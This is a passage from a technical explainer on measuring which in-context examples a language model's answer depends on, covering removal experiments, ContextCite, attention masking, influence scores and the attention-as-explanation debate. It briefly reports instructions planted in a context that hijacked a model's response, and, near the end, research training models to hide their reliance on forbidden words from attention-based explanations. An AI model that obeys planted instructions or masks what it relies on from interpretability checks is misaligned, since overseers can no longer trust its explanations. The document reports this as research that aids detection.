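The analyst next measures each example's removal effect by deleting the example with its label and separator, keeping the other examples in their original order, and having the model score the original answer again. The model should not write a new answer at this stage, because the two runs would then measure the probabilities of different answers.

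If the interface returns only text, the analyst has to estimate probabilities by sampling, and small effects take many samples to detect. Suppose removing an example lowers the probability from 0.65 to 0.60. With 100 samples from each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, which is larger than the effect. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 1,200 samples per prompt.

Removing one example at a time tests the model only when all the other examples remain, and any that overlap with the removed example can make up for its absence. Testing how the model behaves with far fewer examples requires removing several at once.

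### Remove random subsets

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, does this by sampling. It was designed for sentences in documents, but it works the same way for prompt examples:

1. Draw a random subset by keeping or dropping each example with equal probability.
2. Run the model on that subset and record the probability $f$ of the original answer.
3. Repeat, typically 32 to 256 times.
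4. Fit a linear model to the results and use its coefficients as the scores.

If $z_i$ is 1 when example $i$ is in the prompt and 0 when it is not, the linear model is

$$\log\frac{f(z)}{1 - f(z)} \approx b + \sum_i \hat{w}_i z_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which are easier to fit with a straight line than a probability because they aren't limited to values between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose it because they found that a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences of the context. This let them fit 98 sentences with only 32 runs in one case. For a prompt with ten examples, removing them one at a time takes less compute.

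A hypothetical prompt has three examples, A, B and C. The answer has a probability of 0.20 when the prompt includes neither A nor B, 0.60 when it includes exactly one of them, and 0.65 when it includes both. Including C doesn't change these probabilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fit the linear model directly to the probabilities, without the penalty, using each of the eight subsets once.

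Each coefficient is then the average probability with the example minus the average without it. For A, the averages are 0.625 and 0.40, so its coefficient is 0.225. B's is also 0.225, and C's is 0.

| Examples in the prompt | Actual probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only C | 0.20 | 0.2875 |
| One of A and B, with or without C | 0.60 | 0.5125 |
| Both A and B, with or without C | 0.65 | 0.7375 |

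Removing one example at a time from the full prompt gives 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B and 0 for C. Both methods are right about C, but their values for A differ by a factor of more than four.

Adding A raises the probability by 0.40 when B is absent and by 0.05 when B is present. The fitted effect of 0.225 is the average of the two, so it describes how much A matters when B is present half the time. This prompt includes B, so removing A from it would lower the probability by only 0.05. The fitted effect does show that both A and B matter, which is easy to miss when removing one example at a time. Removing both at once shows this directly, since the probability drops by 0.45.

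The gap between the two methods can widen as prompts grow. As with the Shapley value, the average over random subsets mostly covers smaller prompts that nobody sent. With ten examples, a random subset contains five on average. For a claim about the prompt someone sent, it may be better to sample subsets that leave out only two or three examples.

### Do the scores predict further removals?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to judge a set of scores, and both work for scores from any source. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring examples together and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. If $T_k$ is the set of those examples, the drop is

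$$\log p(\hat{y} \mid S, x_q) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid S \setminus T_k, x_q)$$

A method that finds more important examples will produce a larger drop. For $k = 1$, no method can produce a larger drop than single removal, because single removal removes each example in turn and picks the one that causes the largest drop.

The linear datamodeling score uses random subsets. For each one, the analyst adds up the scores of the examples that remain, which gives a prediction of how probable the answer will be relative to other subsets. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the probabilities that the model actually gives:

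$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\bigl\{f(z^{(1)}), \ldots, f(z^{(m)})\bigr\},\ \Bigl\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i z_i^{(1)}, \ldots, \sum_i w_i z_i^{(m)}\Bigr\}\Bigr)$$

Here $z^{(1)}, \ldots, z^{(m)}$ are the sampled subsets, $w_i$ is the score of example $i$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation.

In the case of A, B and C, the fitted effects and the single-removal effects score the same on both measures. Both sets of effects rank A and B first, so both have a top-2 drop of 1.18. Both also put the eight subsets in the right order, so both get a perfect linear datamodeling score of 1. The measures test whether the effects are in the right order and, for the second measure, roughly in the right proportions, but not whether 0.225 or 0.05 is the size of any real effect.

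The linear datamodeling score can also be fairly high when the example scores contain almost no information about which examples matter. Giving A, B and C equal scores produces 0.81 on the same eight subsets, because prompts with more examples tend to give the answer a higher probability. Scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which give the most credit to the useless example, still produce 0.54. A sensible control is to report the result for equal scores as well, or to compare only subsets of the same size, for which equal scores predict no differences.

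Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat single removal, gradients, text similarity and attention weights, although attention came close on Llama-3-8B. In another test, they planted instructions in the context that took over the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* later measured linear datamodeling scores of 0.87 to 0.97 for ContextCite with Llama-3-8B on the same three datasets.

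That paper warns that both measures favour methods based on removal, because the measures themselves remove text. The objection is fair if the goal is to find which passages support an answer, but it matters less for claims about what would happen after a removal. A more serious concern is that these results come from documents, where one or two sentences often contain the answer and a sparse linear model fits well. Ten examples of the same task overlap much more, so such a model may fit them less well.

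### What can spoil a removal

Deleting an example moves every earlier example closer to the query. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* found that models make more use of labels near the query, so some of the measured effect may come from the examples that moved. One control is to replace the deleted example with neutral text of the same length. If the effect stays about the same, the change in position probably didn't cause it.

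An example's score can also depend on its position. Removing the last example puts another one next to the query, so the last example may score highly because of where it is rather than what it contains. To control for this, the analyst can repeat the removals with the examples in several orders and report how much each effect varies. A claim about one answer to one prompt should still use the effect measured in the original order. When sampling subsets, the analyst should keep the remaining examples in their original order, since otherwise the fit mixes the effect of removing examples with the effect of reordering them.

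**Removal can also leave text that is unusual for the model.** The answer may then change because the prompt is unusual, not because information is missing. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens when the words that an attribution method ranks as most important are removed from a sentence. They counted a sentence as unusual if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of ordinary sentences. For an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, deleting words made 20% to 81% of sentences unusual, depending on the attribution method. Replacing the words with placeholder tokens made at least 93% of sentences unusual. For a version fine-tuned for the task, the rates were below 3% for every kind of removal.

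This affected their conclusions about which attribution method was best. With the instruction-tuned model, deleting words, replacing them with placeholders and blocking attention to them produced different rankings of the methods. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead had a second model rewrite the selected words as fluent text, at most 11% of the sentences were unusual, and three rewriting models produced similar rankings.

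Deleting a whole example disrupts the prompt less than deleting words, because the prompt remains a list of complete examples. Blanking out only the input or only the label leaves an incomplete example. Fluent replacement text is a good control in that case, but it adds new content, so it measures the effect of replacing the original text rather than removing it. The analyst can also check the probability the model assigns to each altered prompt and exclude the extremely unlikely ones.

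Removing an example also changes the balance of labels. If a prompt has five "bar" examples and five "foo" examples, removing a "bar" example leaves more "foo" than "bar", and the model may be less likely to answer "bar" whatever the removed example was about. A label can have a strong effect when there are few examples. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) gave models a single example of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and most did best when its label was "entailment".

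Changing the balance of labels can also have sudden effects. In Liu's experiments, Qwen3-8B still classified 42% of dog descriptions correctly when seven of the eight examples had the label "cat", but none when all eight did. These results come from base models without chat training. The usual chat format reduced the effect in at least one chat-trained model.

To separate the effect of an example's content from that of its label, the analyst can compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing other examples that have the same label, since each removal changes the label balance in the same way. The analyst can also replace the removed example with a new one that has the same label. When sampling subsets, the analyst can keep equal numbers of each label. Of the 1,024 subsets of a balanced ten-example prompt, 62 contain examples with only one label, so an unrestricted random sample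 of 32 will include about two of them. If the answer's probability drops sharply in those two runs, they may distort the fitted scores considerably.

Removing an example also changes the balance of the examples in the prompt. If the claim is only that the answer would have changed without the example, that shift is part of the effect being measured. It is a confound if the claim is that the model needed the example's content.

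### Deleting the text or masking attention

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text and describe this as a design choice. The alternative is to leave the text in place and stop the model from attending to it. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give each token a factor $\chi_j$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its term in every attention head. In the notation used earlier for a single head, this gives

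$$\text{head}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \chi_j\, e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} \chi_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}$$

When every factor is 1, this is ordinary attention. Setting the factor to 0 for all the tokens of one example removes that example from both sums, and the remaining attention weights still add up to 1. With this change in every head of every layer, the model computes exactly what it would if the example's text were deleted and every other token kept its original position number.

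To mimic removing an example, the mask has to stop every later position in the prompt from attending to it. If the analyst stops only the final position from attending to example two, information from example two can still reach that position through later examples, so the result measures a more limited change than removal.

Deletion tests what most users want to know, because it produces a prompt that someone could have sent. Masking keeps the remaining text in its original position. Running both is a good test when the model is open, since a large difference between the results suggests that position accounts for part of the effect. But masking isn't neutral either. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiments, blocking attention to the selected words made 63% to 81% of sentences unusual for the instruction-tuned model.

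### Getting by with fewer runs

The compute needed for single removals matters when a prompt has hundreds of examples, or when someone wants scores for every answer a system gives. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) combined several shortcuts to make single removal more than 300 times faster in some settings.

A language model processes text from left to right, so removing the seventh example doesn't affect the keys and values already computed for the first six. Storing and reusing them leaves the scores unchanged. It saves about half the computation in theory and made the removals about 1.6 times faster in practice.

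The other shortcuts are approximations. One removes whole groups first and then examines only the groups with large effects. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the effect of removing a paragraph closely matched the sum of the effects of removing its sentences, with a correlation of 0.97. The effects of prompt examples may not add up this way. If A and B from the case above were in different groups, each group would have an effect of only 0.05, and the method might discard both.

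Another shortcut is to measure the effects of removing examples on a smaller model from the same family. On one question-answering dataset, the effects for models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88, respectively, with the effects for a 70-billion-parameter model. The shortcut could fail for prompts with unusual labels, which small models seem to follow less readily. It would be prudent to check the highest-scoring examples on the model being studied.

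In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues published a method that approximates all the single-removal effects with a number of model calls that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. It treats each example's presence as something that can vary continuously. Let $w_i$ be 0 when example $i$ is fully present and 1 when the model can't attend to it at all, and let $\phi(w)$ be the log-probability of the answer. If $e_i$ means that only example $i$ is masked, a Taylor expansion around the full prompt gives

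$$\phi(e_i) - \phi(0) = \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \frac{1}{6}\frac{\partial^3 \phi}{\partial w_i^3} + \cdots$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the first term for every example at once. Computing the later terms separately for each example, however, would take as much work as removing the examples one by one.

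The method therefore varies all the examples together, each by its own random amount $g_i$, and computes how the gradient changes. To estimate the second derivative for example $i$, it multiplies the change in that example's part of the gradient by $g_i$. With real random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[g_i \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i\, \partial w_j}\, g_j\Bigr] = \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2}$$

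The terms from the other examples average out because their random amounts are independent of $g_i$. The actual method uses complex random numbers to extend the same idea to higher derivatives. It repeats the procedure several times, discards the most extreme estimates and averages the rest. Where the estimates look least certain, it removes the example and measures the effect directly.

To keep the errors proportional to $\varepsilon$, the number of calls grows as

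$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Without the constant factor, this is about 35 calls for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and about 215 for 0.01, whether the prompt has a hundred parts or ten thousand. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it computes derivatives, and it requires access to the model's internals.

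The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. If $T^{(r)}$ contains all the coefficients of order $r$ in the Taylor expansion, including those that involve several examples at once, its overall size must satisfy

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every positive $B$ and every order $r$, where $\alpha(B)$ doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. In other words, the higher-order terms have to shrink very quickly. The assumption is plausible when the answer's probability changes smoothly as examples fade out. It is less safe when the model's behaviour changes abruptly, as it did when Liu gave all eight examples the same label, although that experiment changed labels and didn't mask anything.

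The evidence from a real model is still slight. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages, of which only the seventh contained the answer. They directly measured the effect of removing that passage and used the new method for the other eleven. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier method with the same number of random draws. But the eleven passages were all irrelevant to the question, and they acknowledge that removing each of the twelve in turn may be faster at this size.

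## Telling useful examples from examples the model used

The removal effects described so far apply to one answer from one prompt. Someone choosing examples for a system that will handle thousands of queries needs to know which examples raise accuracy overall, so they average over many queries and prompts. This average is weak evidence about any single answer, because large effects on individual queries can cancel out or be diluted.

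Suppose an analyst removes each of three examples in turn and measures how much the probability of the correct label drops on five queries.

| Example | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Query 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | +0.25 | +0.35 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| C | +0.40 | −0.40 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

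Anyone choosing examples should keep A. But it would be wrong to tell the person who sent query 5 that the model relied on A, because removing A doesn't change the prediction for that query. C seems to have little effect if we look only at its average, but it moved four of the five predictions by at least 0.3.

On query 5, the model relied heavily on B, and B did harm. If the correct label has a probability of 0.30 with B in the prompt and 0.75 without it, B turned a right answer into a wrong one. Usefulness is an example's effect on the probability of the correct label, while reliance is its effect on the probability of the answer the model gave. When there are two labels and the model is wrong, these effects have the same size and opposite signs.

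Averaging accuracy instead of probability hides even more of an example's effect, because accuracy changes only when the model's answer does. If A raised the probability of the correct label on query 1 from 0.60 to 0.90, it had no effect on accuracy for that query.

### In-context influences

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, scored examples by their average effect on accuracy. For each task they took a pool of 400 labelled examples and drew random subsets of a fixed size $k$, between 10 and 52 depending on how many examples fit in the model's input. They prompted the model with each subset $S_i$ and recorded its accuracy $f(S_i)$ on a separate validation set, usually of 200 queries. An example's in-context influence is the mean accuracy of the prompts that include it minus the mean accuracy of those that don't:

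$$\mathcal{I}(x_j) = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{S_i \ni x_j} f(S_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M - N_j}\sum_{S_i \not\ni x_j} f(S_i)$$

Here $M$ is the number of subsets and $N_j$ is the number of subsets that contain example $j$. On average, $N_j$ was at least 30. The method needs no gradients, so it also works on a model that one can only query.

They also fitted a linear model that predicts $f(S_i)$ from which examples are in the subset. They used its coefficients as a second set of scores, called in-context datamodels. ContextCite fits the same kind of model, but to the probability of one particular answer.

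Nguyen and Wong tested both scores on nine tasks with seven language models of 6 to 30 billion parameters. They compared seven ways of choosing examples. Choosing those with the highest influence scores had an average rank of 2.96, and choosing those with the highest datamodel scores had an average rank of 2.98. The next best method, which reused the most accurate random subset, averaged 3.62. Nguyen and Wong then sorted each pool into five equal bins by influence and drew prompts at random from each bin. The table gives the accuracy of prompts from the top bin minus that of prompts from the bottom bin, in percentage points, for six of the tasks.

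| Task | GPT-J | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 16.3 |
| RTE | 1.3 | 5.1 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| WIC | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| ARC (easy) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| PIQA | 0.3 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| WSC | −5.8 | −8.4 | −1.7 | 10.8 |

The 16.3-point gap on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice question-answering task, is the largest Nguyen and Wong found. The gap on PIQA was close to zero. They say the scores may not have captured which examples help on PIQA and WIC, and suspect that models' preference for certain labels hurts more when there are only two options. The WSC gaps are hard to interpret because its test set has only 154 questions.

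Even where the gap is large, each example's own score is tiny. One harmful example, a mislabelled WIC item about the word "tea", has an influence of −0.007 on LLaMA-7B, which is a difference of between one and two correct answers over 200 validation queries. Large gaps appear when a prompt consists entirely of high-scoring or low-scoring examples, and an OpenBookQA prompt contains 52 examples.

The fixed subset size also affects what a score of zero means. A prompt without example $j$ has another example in its place, so the influence compares $j$ with a typical substitute and not with an empty slot. If each example simply added an amount $v_i$ to accuracy, the influence would be

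$$\mathcal{I}(x_j) = v_j - \bar{v}_{-j}$$

where $\bar{v}_{-j}$ is the average over the rest of the pool. An example that helps as much as the others scores zero, and one that helps less scores below zero. If one tried every possible subset, the influences in a pool would always add up to exactly zero, even if every example in it were helpful. The datamodel coefficients have a similar ambiguity. Because every subset contains $k$ examples, adding a constant to all the coefficients and subtracting $k$ times that constant from the intercept leaves the predictions unchanged.

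Usefulness also depends on the model. On each task, all seven models shared at most four of their most helpful or most harmful examples. On WIC, influence had no correlation with an example's length, its similarity to the queries, or how predictable its text was to the model. Usefulness depends on position too. In a test with four examples per prompt, influences were about 2 percentage points larger in size for the example nearest the query than for the first. The scores average over positions, but any particular answer came from a prompt with one fixed order.

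### Relied on but harmful

A model can rely on something that makes its output worse, and the forecasting model Chronos-2 is a clear case. It uses attention to combine several time series when it forecasts each of them. In *Pooling Helps, Learned Weighting Hurts In-Context*, Fore, Inder and colleagues (2026) gave it groups of eight recordings from one sensor, such as a tide gauge, taken at different times, so that each recording served as an example for the others. They then replaced the model's attention weights across the recordings with equal weights and compared the forecasts.

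On European electricity demand with the longer recordings, weighting the recordings equally cut the error by 3.2% compared with forecasting each series alone. Shuffling the model's own weights among the recordings gave the same result. When each weight stayed on the recording the model had assigned it to, the error was 18.6 percentage points higher, which made the forecasts 15.4% worse than with no examples. The forecasts clearly depended on which recordings the model weighted most, and its choice made them less accurate.

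The learned weights made forecasts noticeably worse in 8 of the 10 settings that Fore and colleagues tested with example recordings. The main cause seems to be that Chronos-2 compares recordings position by position, while their daily or tidal cycles started at different points. When the cycles were aligned, the learned weights made forecasts noticeably worse in only two settings. Without alignment, making the weights equal in just the first of the model's twelve blocks improved forecasts in all ten. Most of the example recordings were useful in themselves, so showing that a model relies on its weights does not show that the weights rank the examples by usefulness.

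### Weights found by search

Other methods set out to improve the weights. The search in *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* needs no data beyond the prompt. It hides each example's label in turn, asks the model to predict that label from the rest of the prompt, and averages the log-probabilities of the correct labels:

$$\text{MSP}(w) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(y_i \mid \text{prompt with label } i \text{ hidden},\, x_i;\, w)$$

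The search goes through the examples in order, tries weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for each, and keeps the one that gives the best score. With eight examples per prompt, these weights raised average accuracy over eight tasks from 59.1% to 65.9% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 72.8% to 75.1% for one with 13 billion.

These weights can't show which examples mattered for a given query, because the search sets them before there is a query and they stay the same for every query. They also don't rank the examples by quality. On a sentiment task, examples with a weight of 1.0 gave an average accuracy of 65.2% when each was the only example in the prompt. Examples scaled down to 0.9 gave 61.4%, and examples scaled up to 1.1 gave 58.3%. Examples at the start of the prompt also tended to get higher weights than those in the middle.

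A higher weight can even reduce the attention an example receives. The version of the method that produced these results multiplies an example's keys by its weight, so an attention score of $s$ becomes $ws$ before the softmax. A weight of 1.1 raises a score of 2 to 2.2, which increases the example's term in the softmax by 22%, but it lowers a score of −2 to −2.2, which shrinks the term by 18%. A weight of zero would set the score to zero, and since $e^0 = 1$, the example would still receive attention. The method's other version multiplies the attention weights themselves and rescales them, so a weight of zero would remove the example from that attention head's sum.

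### A trained weight for each group of examples

Hong, van Krieken and colleagues (2025), in *Mixtures of In-Context Learners*, split the examples into groups $D_1, \ldots, D_k$ and have the model answer the query once for each group. They combine the answers with trained weights:

$$p(y \mid D, x_q) \propto \exp\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \log p(y \mid D_i, x_q)\Bigr]$$

Hong and colleagues learned the weights by gradient descent on separate labelled data and used the same weights for every query. They also trained a small network to produce weights for new groups from the examples alone, without reading the query. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 30 examples, each in its own group, learned weights gave 81.3% accuracy at detecting offensive tweets, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary prompt and 73.4% for a mixture with equal weights.

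With two labels, the log-odds of the mixture's answer are the weighted sum of the groups' log-odds, so we can calculate exactly how removing a group without retraining would change the answer. In this invented case, the three groups' contributions add up to 0.44, which gives "bar" a probability of 0.608.

| Group | Weight | Group's log-odds for "bar" | Contribution | Probability of "bar" without the group |
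|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.587 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.411 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.45 | 0.709 |

The first group has the largest weight but hardly matters for this query, because the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to the possible answers when given that group's examples. Removing the second group changes the answer. An explanation of a mixture's answer should report each group's contribution, which the system has already computed.

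A negative weight means that the mixture moves away from whatever the group predicts, so it is still using the group. These groups mattered a great deal in the experiments. When Hong and colleagues trained the weights on offensive tweets without allowing negative values, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 76.1%. When they trained as usual and then ignored the groups with negative weights, it fell to 74.5%.

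A negative weight can be a sign of a bad example. When half of the examples came from an unrelated sentiment dataset, their weights averaged −0.006, compared with 0.011 for the examples that belonged to the task. But a good example can get a negative weight too. Suppose one group's log-odds contain the right signal plus a constant lean towards "offensive", and another group's contain only the lean. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal. The second group adds no information about the tweet, even though its labels may all be correct, but removing it would bring the lean back. Trained weights can evidently correct for such a lean. With 29 offensive examples and one inoffensive one, accuracy was 28.5% for an ordinary prompt, 40.2% for a mixture with equal weights, and 77.8% for one with trained weights.

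If a group's weight is exactly zero, the mixture does not rely on it for any query, at least while the other weights stay fixed. Most example weights can't support a conclusion this strong, but even a zero weight doesn't show that the group's examples are useless. If two groups always give the same predictions, weights of 0.6 and 0 produce the same answers as weights of 0.3 and 0.3, so training may give either group a weight of zero. The weight is also little evidence of how the model uses the examples in an ordinary prompt, where it reads them all together and each can change how it processes the next.

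Trained weights are meaningful only in combination with the others they were trained with. Hong and colleagues trained a mixture of 90 single-example groups that reached 83.4% accuracy. When they kept only the 30 examples with the highest weights, accuracy fell to 74.3%. Thirty randomly chosen examples with weights trained for them reached 81.3%.

Some systems do set weights separately for each query. *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-context Learning* (2023) weights each group of examples by its similarity to the query, and *One Prompt is not Enough* (2024) sends each query only to the group with the most similar examples. In the second system, the groups that don't receive the query cannot have affected the model's answer, but it is still unknown which examples in the chosen group mattered.

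### Weights that the user imposes

*Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* starts from weights that statisticians already had a use for. Suppose some rows of a table are incomplete and an analyst keeps only the complete ones. If rows of a certain kind are complete only a quarter of the time, each one that remains gets a weight of 4 to stand in for those that are missing. The method puts the weight $W_i$ of each row into every attention head:

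$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{W_i\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_t W_t\, e^{s_{tj}}}$$

In this formula, $i$ is the labelled row and $j$ is the row that attends to it. Giving a row a weight of 2 changes the sums in the same way as adding a second copy of it. In a model that ignores row order, the weight and the copy are equivalent at every layer, apart from any preprocessing that depends on the whole table. The weights cancel out if they are all equal, and a weight of zero removes the row, as the attention mask in the previous section does.

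A row with a weight of 2 counts double in every head by construction, but that doesn't mean it mattered twice as much for the prediction. For example, if all the rows near the query have the same label, shifting weight among them may not change the prediction.

Whether the weights have their intended effect also depends on how the model was trained. One test used 156 datasets in which a row's chance of being complete depended on both its inputs and its label. Adding weights to the existing model, TabPFN-3.5, raised its average accuracy only from 75.7% to 76.1%. After about half an hour of further training on synthetic weighted tasks, the same weights in the same formula raised accuracy from 75.7% to 81.3%. The original model did respond to weights in other tasks, and they noticeably improved its score on one form of choosing treatments for patients.

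A model can also apply its weights exactly as intended without any change in accuracy. When a row's chance of being complete depended only on its inputs, weighting did not change the best possible prediction, and the further-trained model scored 83.6% without weights and 83.5% with them.

Attention to the examples is also only part of how they affect the output. *ICL-R* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text, and splits the change that examples cause in a head's output into four parts. Information read directly from the examples made up 25.1% of the total on average. The rest came from changes in how the query's own tokens attended to each other, changes in those tokens' values, and the interaction of the two. Raising the weight on the examples in such a model would also lower the attention that the query's tokens give each other, because a head's attention shares must add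 up to one. It could change those tokens' values too, through earlier layers, so there is no reason to expect the output to change in proportion to the weight. To find out how much a row's weight matters for one prediction, the user has to change that weight, keep everything else fixed and run the model again.

Users can also write a score next to each example in the prompt, but then nothing in the computation forces the model to follow it. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* compared such scores with the attention that five language models gave to each example. The rank correlations averaged 0.29 to 0.43 across layers and peaked at 0.46 to 0.71 in the later layers. The models' attention seems to have reflected the scores to some extent, but this correlation doesn't show that the scores changed the answers.

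## Reading attention weights over the examples

An attention weight links one position to one earlier position, in one head of one layer. If a prompt has ten examples of 20 tokens each, the final arrow can attend to 200 example tokens. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads, so one run produces 230,400 attention weights from that arrow to the examples. Scoring each example requires summarizing these weights, and two reasonable ways of summarizing the same run can rank the examples differently.

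### From thousands of weights to one score per example

Most summaries have the form

$$a_i = \sum_h c_h \, \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{t \in O} \sum_{s \in E_i} \alpha^{(h)}_{ts}$$

Here $E_i$ is the set of tokens that count as example $i$, $O$ is the set of positions whose attention the analyst reads, and $c_h$ is how much head $h$ counts. Averaging over all heads gives every $c_h$ the same value, while picking a single head sets all the others to zero.

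$E_i$ can cover the whole example or only part of it, such as its label. Summing the weights over the tokens favours long examples, and averaging them favours short ones. If the 20 tokens of the cold soup example receive 0.30 in total and the 8 tokens of a shorter complaint receive 0.20, the cold soup example ranks first by sum but second by mean (0.015 against 0.025). *InfoMem* (2026) uses attention to score passages of a long text, and tries both the total weight on a passage and the largest weight on any one of its tokens.

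For a one-token label, $O$ is usually just the last position in the prompt, but longer answers span several positions. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) had language models predict numbers from example rows and averaged attention over all the tokens of the predicted number. GPT-4o-mini writes 0.1875 as four tokens, and the later ones can attend to the digits already written as well as to the examples. *InfoMem* reads attention from the tokens of the correct answer, which may differ from the answer the model would have given.

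The choice of heads probably matters most. *RCStat* (2025) compares heads within one layer of a model that had to find a number in a text. The best head attended sharply to the right number, while the worst spread its attention over mostly irrelevant tokens. Some recent models also limit which layers an analyst can use. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers built from Gemma 4 and Qwen models. Some Gemma layers let a token attend only to the 1,024 tokens before it, and some Qwen layers use a form of linear attention that doesn't produce the usual attention weights. Their analysis therefore used only the layers in which a token can attend to all earlier tokens, which left 320 heads in the largest Gemma model.

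Averaging over heads can reverse a ranking. Take three examples and two heads, and ignore the rest of the prompt.

| Example | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

Suppose head 1 supplies all the information that determines the label, and head 2 only tracks punctuation. Head 1 gives A twice the weight of B, but head 2 attends mostly to B, so B's average weight is much higher than A's. Averaging counts both heads equally, even though only head 1 affects the label.

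### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. These models were tiny by today's standards. Most had a single attention layer on top of an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and carries information forward from earlier words. The attention layer formed a weighted average of the LSTM's vectors, and the model computed its answer from that average.

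Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weight on each word with the effect of removing the word. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. The average correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets and classes. Removal effects are also an imperfect standard, but they correlated more strongly with gradients than with attention, by over 0.2 on average.

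Attention weights matched removal effects and gradients much more closely in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. Their correlation with removal effects was about 0.375 higher on average than in the LSTM. Their correlation with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM. A large part of the problem therefore seems to be that the LSTM mixes information across words before the attention layer, so the vector at one word also contains information about the words around it.

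Two further tests changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights randomly among the words, the output often changed very little. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output, and very often found them. For example, one model gave a negative film review a score of 0.01, where 1 would be positive, and weighted the word "waste" most heavily. An alternative set of weights that was highest on "was" gave the same score. Random shuffling changed the score by a median of 0.006.

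In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the largest weight changed the decision more often than removing a random one, but in most cases neither removal changed it. They then removed weights one at a time until the decision changed. This generally took more removals when they started with the largest attention weights than when they ordered the weights by gradients. Attention gave some information about importance, but less than gradients did.

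Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that an output can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights that gives the same output doesn't show that the first set explains nothing. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights freely for each text, whereas a model has to compute its weights from the input. On several of the datasets, models with equal weights on every word did almost as well as models with trained attention, so these datasets were a poor test of whether attention mattered.

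Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They fixed each set of attention weights, original and alternative, inside a simple model that processed words separately. The model was more accurate with the original weights, which suggests that the original attention had captured something about which words mattered.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020) that a model can also learn to hide what it uses. They chose a set of forbidden words $I$ and added a penalty to the training objective:

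$$-\lambda \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\Bigr)$$

The penalty grows as the total attention on the forbidden words approaches 1, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In one task, models had to tell surgeons from physicians in short biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. With the penalty, attention to gendered words fell almost to zero, but accuracy hardly dropped because the models still used those words. Models with an LSTM moved the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. Simpler models made the vectors of the forbidden words larger, so a tiny share of attention was enough to use them.

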